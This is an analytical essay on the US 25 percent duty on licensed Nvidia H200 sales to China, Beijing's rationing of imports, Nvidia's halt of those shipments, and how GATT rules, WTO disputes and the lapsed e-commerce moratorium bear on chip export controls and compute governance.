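Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China in that quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. This was a large increase on "trivial" but only about 2 percent of the $108 billion total revenue Nvidia had forecast. At $30,000 each, the sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, roughly an eighth of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

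On 17 November Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none.

Chinese companies were meanwhile ordering other Nvidia hardware on a much larger scale. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia may not deliver them all, but the orders are worth nearly 15 times the quarter's licensed sales. The performance limit on chips that Nvidia can sell freely may therefore matter more to Chinese compute than Washington's licensing terms for the H200.

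### What the duty could have raised

At 25 percent, the duty on $2.4 billion of sales comes to $600 million. That is the most it could have raised on the quarter's sales, and it assumes that:

- everything Nvidia sold under licence fell within the duty's performance bands
- all of it passed through the United States and paid duty on entry
- customs officers valued the chips at the price the Chinese customers paid.

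The last assumption is the most doubtful. Duty is a percentage of the customs value, which US law generally bases on the price in the sale that brings the goods into the country. If Nvidia is the importer, that price could be what it pays its manufacturers, which is far less than what it charges Tencent. The customs value also excludes design work done in the United States. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in the previous quarter, so its costs were about a quarter of its selling price.

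| What customs taxes | Duty on the quarter's sales |
|---|---|
| The full price paid by the Chinese buyer | $600 million |
| That price, less a duty Nvidia has already added to it | $480 million |
| Nvidia's production cost, at a 75 percent gross margin | $150 million |

In the last case the government would receive about 6 percent of the sale price, less than the 15 percent it had wanted from the H20. The administration and Nvidia may have agreed on a higher valuation to keep the President's promise of 25 percent.

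The duty is due when a chip enters the United States, whether or not Nvidia sells it in China. On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If all of them had come through the United States and been taxed at a value of $30,000 each, the Treasury would have collected $4.5 billion, which Nvidia could not get back without drawback. The volume limit would also imply that American customers had bought at least 1.2 million H200s. But Nvidia may not have sent all of these chips by the licensed route, so $4.5 billion is an upper limit on the duty collected.

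### Who pays

The law requires the importer to pay the duty, so China pays only if Nvidia raises its price. Supporters like the idea that China pays for its access to American technology. President Trump said the policy would "benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Suppose an H200 costs Nvidia $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000, and that customs taxes the full price. Nvidia's shareholders would pay the $7,500 duty if the company absorbed it, leaving a profit of $15,000 on each chip, and the Chinese customer would pay if Nvidia raised the price to $37,500. Chinese buyers could probably have afforded the higher price, though Nvidia doesn't publish what it charged. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server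 with eight H200s, three times as much as a year earlier. The duty on eight chips would be at most $60,000.

### Whether the sales keep China on American technology

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive until November, had long argued that export controls encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler made a similar case when BIS changed the rule, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese engineers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will want to keep using them, leaving Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers.

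Events since January don't fit this argument well. Washington relaxed its control, and Beijing responded by rationing the chips and telling companies to use more Chinese ones. Huang's supporters can reply that years of American restrictions had already taught Chinese officials not to depend on American suppliers, so the relaxation came too late. They may be right, but then selling H200s now does little to win China back.

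Supporters of the duty have a better argument in the conditions attached to each sale, but these are an argument for licensing some sales rather than for charging a duty on them, because a licence without a duty could carry the same conditions. A smuggled chip comes with no conditions, whereas Tencent has to name any remote users it expects in China and seven other countries, and say how it will keep out military users. If it rents out the chips, it may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't cover. BIS can refuse the next application if Tencent breaks these promises, but American officials would have great difficulty checking any of this inside a Chinese data centre.

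### What the charge does to the control

According to Technopolis News, the arrangement infuriated China hawks who wanted to limit the computing power of Chinese AI labs. A $7,500 duty on an H200 doesn't make the chip any less useful to the Chinese military or to a rival AI developer, so Washington had no security reason to collect it, whether or not the chip is safe to sell.

Many sales arguably fall between these extremes, and a tax is a normal way to discourage an activity that carries some risk. To do that, the tax should rise with the risk, so that a laboratory with military ties pays more than a video app. The 25 percent duty is the same for every buyer, and it is small compared with what buyers were willing to pay, so it would hardly reduce demand.

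Critics also worry that the revenue gives officials a reason to approve sales. At the October quarter's rate of sales, the duty could raise at most $2.4 billion a year, about 1 percent of the roughly $195 billion the United States collected in customs duties in its 2025 financial year. That is a weak incentive, but much larger sales would strengthen it. The Financial Times reported that the American allowance was up to 100,000 chips for each approved company. If ten companies bought that many at $30,000 each, the duty could raise $7.5 billion.

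The sequence of American offers gives the critics some evidence. In the summer of 2025 Washington offered China the H20 for a 15 percent share, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Four months later Washington offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, for 25 percent. A buyer could reasonably conclude that refusing the first offer had led to a better one. But in November 2026 Washington still barred direct exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, even though Beijing had refused most of the H200s too.

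BIS tightened its rules again in November, when it required licences for chips going to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that this could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. An administration that put chip revenue first would probably not have done this. A critic could answer that the US government earns no duty on chips sold to a data centre in Malaysia, so it restricted sales that earned it nothing and left the taxed route open. The more obvious explanation is that officials had evidence of diversion and Chinese use of rented chips, but the new rule is consistent with both explanations.

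The effect on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan is harder to judge. If Washington will license a chip for a 25 percent payment, a Dutch minister has to explain why a company should give up sales of chipmaking machines to China without compensation. Controlling machine exports may still be worthwhile, since the machines would let China make its own chips for years, while an H200 adds a fixed amount of compute and then wears out. Substantial chip sales have lasted only one quarter, which is too short for this grievance to show up in Dutch or Japanese licensing decisions.

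### Beijing's own licences

China has limited H200 imports by requiring the National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, to approve each purchase. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get limited quantities for training AI models, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

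A sale needs approval from both governments, so the stricter one decides the volume:

| H200s | Number |
|---|---|
| American allowance, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Total Chinese approvals expected in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October, at $30,000 each | about 80,000 |

By these figures, Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's. The American figure is based on the most generous reading of the licences, and the volume cap might have kept sales below it. But the chips in Hong Kong alone are three times what China was expected to approve.

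Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, but that the city can't power that many chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the same American controls apply there. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong lets Beijing give Chinese companies the use of them without opening the mainland market.

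Brazil and India have also used this kind of protection. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Chinese officials seem to have reserved scarce Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips lag furthest behind, and left inference to domestic makers. In August, James (2026) concluded in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips were already taking over the market and that the approvals had come too late for Nvidia.

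The worldwide shortage of AI chips probably explains part of the rise in the unofficial price of an H200 server. If rationing by the Chinese and US governments explained all of it, the rationing would affect buyers like a 200 percent duty, except that the money would go to dealers instead of a treasury. Even allowing for the shortage, Chinese AI companies paid far more because of the two governments' limits than the 25 percent duty could have cost them.

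### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. There are at least three possible reasons, all from the same fortnight. Reuters had just reported the stock of chips stuck in Hong Kong, so Nvidia may have had no approved customers left. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) linked the halt to tighter American rules, which BIS had announced the day before. And Huang had resigned the previous week over allegations about his private life, which had brought Nvidia's sales to China under closer scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026).

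On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's board also set up a committee on national security, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, who became Nvidia's first chair, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News interprets the halt as a sign that Nvidia would rather lose the revenue than keep testing Washington's patience. The forecast of zero sales is consistent with that interpretation, but a lack of Chinese approvals would explain it equally well.

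Why the trade ended matters for the debate over charging a duty on licensed chips. If it ended because of Beijing's refusals, the duty had little to do with it, and the episode is better evidence about Chinese industrial policy than about American controls. If Nvidia withdrew because of political pressure in Washington, the taxed trade was easier to end than critics feared, since $600 million a quarter did not create a group of officials able to protect it.

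The episode shows that the US government can collect a duty on a controlled chip on its way to China, and that the buyer's government can make the arrangement nearly worthless. It can't show how American officials would behave after several years of steady income, or whether Chinese developers would have stayed with Nvidia if Beijing had let them buy freely. BIS has not withdrawn the January rule and the duty is still in force, so Nvidia or AMD could resume sales if both governments agreed. A better test of the erosion view would come if Washington allowed exports of a Blackwell chip in return for a higher percentage, as it did when it moved from the H20 to the H200.

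## What trade law allows

The H200 arrangement joined a selective export licence to a duty on goods that the United States had promised to let in free. Both seem to conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. Four of its articles matter most for AI hardware:

- **Article I** contains the MFN rule. It covers export formalities as well as import duties, and members must extend any advantage "immediately and unconditionally".
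- **Article II** holds each member to its schedule, the list of its bound rates. ITA members wrote their zero rates into these schedules.
- **Article XI** bans restrictions on imports and exports other than duties, taxes and charges. It mentions export licences by name.
- **Article XXI** lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain cases. Subparagraph (ii) covers trade in arms and in other goods that supply a military, directly or indirectly. Subparagraph (iii) covers war "or other emergency in international relations".

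The GATT restricts export licences more than export taxes, while the US Constitution forbids export taxes but allows licences. The US government's plan to take 15 percent of H20 revenue would probably have complied with the GATT's Article XI, but charging it only on sales to China would have been a problem under Article I.

### How panels read the security exception

Governments long avoided testing Article XXI. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against it. The other members voted the complaint down 17 to 1 without deciding whether the licences broke Article I, according to Jaffe's 2026 law journal article *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*.

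The first ruling on the security exception came in 2019. After seizing Crimea, Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued, with American support, that panels (the WTO's courts of first instance) could not review a security claim. The panel disagreed. It accepted that a government largely decides for itself what its security interests are and how to protect them, provided it acts in good faith and the measure has a plausible link to the interest. But it held that panels decide whether there is a war or an emergency. It found that there was one and ruled for Russia.

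Saudi Arabia failed the plausibility test in 2020 because it could not show how refusing to prosecute piracy of a Qatari broadcaster's programmes protected it from terrorism. In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium duties and its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese, because they found no emergency in international relations. The Hong Kong panel described such an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states.

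### A licence for some countries only

Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send a rack of advanced chips to a Malaysian company but not to an ordinary German buyer. On its face, this denies Malaysia an advantage that Article I extends to every member.

Article XI looks like the bigger obstacle. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken it by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors. In 1999 another panel ruled, in a case about Indian import licences, that any licensing system that leaves officials free to refuse is a restriction. BIS decides licences case by case, so its system fits that description. India's import authorisations for laptops and servers might fit it too, even though officials have approved nearly all of them.

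Jaffe still considers the American case a close call. No panel has ruled that security-based export controls break either article, and American lawyers could argue that the drafters of Article XI meant only licences that share out a quota. But WTO members agreed in 2012 to report all their export restrictions and name the rule that justifies each one, which suggests that security controls need a justification. It is also unclear how Article XI applies to American rules on a rack shipped from Malaysia to Brazil without passing through the United States.

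Subparagraph (ii) is probably the best American defence for controls on China, since the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. No panel has interpreted this subparagraph, but the Hong Kong panel implied that it is easier to satisfy than the emergency test. The defence is weaker for controls on Malaysia or Brazil, where Washington would have to argue that chips might be passed on to a military user.

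Allowing H200 sales to China slightly weakens the US legal defence of its export ban. China could ask how the ban can be necessary when Washington waives it for approved buyers and collects a duty. The United States could reply that every licence carries conditions on military use, which would probably satisfy a panel that requires only a plausible link.

### A duty on goods bound at zero

The United States bound its tariffs on computers and semiconductors at zero, so January's 25 percent duty exceeds the US ceiling. The duty doesn't break Article I, because it applies to chips from every country. The relief promised to Taiwanese companies that build American chip plants might break Article I if companies from elsewhere can't get it on the same terms.

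The White House defends the duty by pointing to American dependence on foreign chips. The WTO panels on the steel tariffs rejected a similar argument about military supplies and metals for critical infrastructure. Chips have more obvious military uses than most steel, but the duty does little to reduce dependence on Taiwan because it exempts most American users and falls mainly on chips bound for China.

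### A tariff rate that depends on export policy

USTR has proposed a tariff of either 18 or 25 percent for Malaysia, depending partly on how it judges Malaysia's commitments, which include export controls. Article I rules out this kind of conditional treatment, and Article II rules out either rate on any product for which the United States has bound its tariff at a lower rate.

Members of a free trade area may charge each other lower duties only if they remove duties on substantially all trade between them. An agreement that leaves a 19 percent tariff on most Malaysian goods falls far short of that requirement. The security exception would also be hard to use, because a tariff on Malaysian furniture has only a remote link to smuggled chips, especially when the same rate depends on dairy imports and digital taxes.

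| Measure | Article I | Article II | Article XI | Security defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for some countries only | Arguable breach | Not relevant | Probable breach | Fairly strong for China, weaker for others |
| 25 percent duty on H200s | No breach if it is the same for all | Breach | Not relevant | Weak |
| Tariff rate tied to a partner's export policy | Breach | Breach where the rate exceeds the ceiling | Not relevant | Weak |

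China argued in a 2018 complaint that the American Section 301 duties, which apply only to Chinese goods, violated Articles I and II of the GATT, according to USTR's *Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China*. A panel agreed with China in 2020, and the United States appealed. USTR still lists the case as pending.

### Where the disputes stand

| Complaint | Ruling | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, transit | For Russia, 2019 | Final |
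| China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the United States, steel and aluminium | Against the United States, 2022 | Appealed |
| EU and Japan against India, IT tariffs | Against India, 2023 | Appealed |
| Taiwan against India, IT tariffs | Against India, 2023 | In April 2026, members put off adoption until October |
| China against India, IT goods | None yet | Panel agreed in June 2026 |
| China against the United States, chip controls | None | Consultations since December 2022 |
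| Brazil against the United States, Section 301 duties | None yet | First request for a panel blocked in November 2026 |

India's defence of its phone tariffs is the most relevant to AI hardware. India argued that the products fell under the expanded agreement of 2015, which it never joined, according to India Seatrade News (2025). The panels looked instead at India's own schedule, which committed it to zero tariffs on the goods. If India had won, a government could argue that a rack of AI chips is a new product that nobody had considered in 1996, and the ITA would cover less with each generation of hardware.

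Taiwan and India asked to postpone adoption of the ruling in their case while they tried to settle it, according to Deccan Herald's *WTO accepts request of India, Taipei to defer ICT import duty dispute*. China then complained that India charges more than its bound rates on a dozen IT goods, according to Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia. Energetica India's *India blocks China's WTO panel request against solar PLI scheme* lists semiconductors, integrated circuits and wafers among the goods. India blocked the first request for a panel, but a country can do that only once, and in June WTO members agreed to set one up (Business Recorder's *WTO body agrees to examine Indian solar tariffs, official says*).

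China's complaint against American chip controls has moved much more slowly. The United States agreed to talks but said national security was a political matter the WTO could not review. Taiwan joined the talks, but the United States refused Russia's request to join. China expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, without taking it to a panel.

China may have good reasons to wait. It restricts its own exports of gallium, rare earths and other materials, so a strict reading of Article XI could be used against it. If it lost, the U.S. chip controls would gain a legitimacy they now lack, and even a win would probably have no practical effect.

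### Appealing into the void

WTO members adopt a panel report unless they decide by consensus not to, so adoption is almost automatic. The losing member must then comply or face WTO-authorised retaliation. But if it appeals, members can't adopt the report until the Appellate Body has heard the case.

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the body had created obligations that members never agreed to. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave its policy unchanged. India did this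 twice over its IT tariffs, and VATupdate's *India appeals second panel report in dispute regarding Indian tech tariffs* (2023) covers the second appeal. The United States did the same in 2026 after losing a case about subsidies in its Inflation Reduction Act, according to Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026).

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States and India have not joined. Brazil's complaint about American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent is therefore unlikely to lead to a binding result, even if a panel upholds it.

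American courts have constrained tariffs far more than the WTO has. The Supreme Court ended the reciprocal tariffs in less than a year, while the steel duties that a WTO panel ruled against in 2022 are now higher. The WTO still helps governments settle some disagreements without a ruling. Members reported that they had fully or partly resolved 35 percent of the 241 concerns raised in its goods council between 1995 and May 2026, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

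### Rented compute and the lapsed moratorium

The WTO commitment that came closest to covering rented compute was the promise not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", usually called the moratorium. It expired in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Cameroon could not agree to renew it. Brazil and Türkiye wanted to extend it for two years and the United States for nearly five, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026).

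USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a deal that 164 members supported. Participants from Africa, South America and Asia told Third World Network that American negotiating strategy was largely at fault. Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension in May, but the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences, again reached no decision in October (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

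Twenty-three members pledged in May not to charge such duties on one another, and 67 are bringing into force a separate agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans them. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned that agreement's status at the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

Members never agreed on what the moratorium covered, and the answer for rented compute depends on which of three readings is right:

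| Reading | What the promise covered | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The signal but not its content | Not covered |
| Middle | Products once sold in physical form, such as films and software | Probably not covered |
| Broad | Everything sent over a network | Probably covered |

Jose says the broad reading might include data hosting, which is close to renting a server. The two new pledges use this reading, so their members have probably given up the option of charging customs duties on rented compute. The EU has long argued that customs duties don't apply to services at all.

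A government outside these pledges could now try to charge customs duty on electronic transmissions, perhaps to stop customers from avoiding its duty on servers, but it would have trouble working out what to tax. Suppose a company pays $50,000 to train a model on chips in Virginia and then downloads the model as a file. Customs officers would have to decide whether the import was worth $50,000 or what the model might sell for, and when the model entered the country. Taxing the payment, as Brazil already does, is much simpler, and the moratorium never clearly prevented that. Its expiry has therefore changed little for compute so far.

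### Weak rules and tariff certainty

In practice, trade law is too weak to constrain compute governance, but the broken appeal system is only part of the reason. The controls on China would have a fair chance of being upheld under Article XXI even if the Appellate Body were working. A working appeal system would be a much greater obstacle to the H200 duty and to tariffs that depend on a partner's export policy.

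Weaker rules also take away the certainty that made the ITA effective. Countries that joined reluctantly saw their exports grow more than lower duties alone would explain, probably because companies trusted the zero rates to last. Even a small loss of trust could be expensive. If a server maker sees a one-in-ten chance that its main market will impose a 25 percent duty, the expected duty is 2.5 percent, about the average that the ITA's founders and other willing members charged the year before they joined.

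The principle of equal treatment is also in doubt. The United States told WTO members in October that it wants to reform the principle, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). If members could legally offer lower tariffs to countries that share their export controls, the leverage view would have a firmer legal basis, but a zero rate would no longer be guaranteed to all members.

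So far the damage is limited. ITA membership is still growing, and China's case against India suggests that governments still think the bound rates are worth defending. Most members keep their duties at zero because their own companies want cheap computers. Factories that sell servers to the United States have lost the most certainty, while a cloud company in Malaysia can still expect to import server racks duty-free if it gets the licence.
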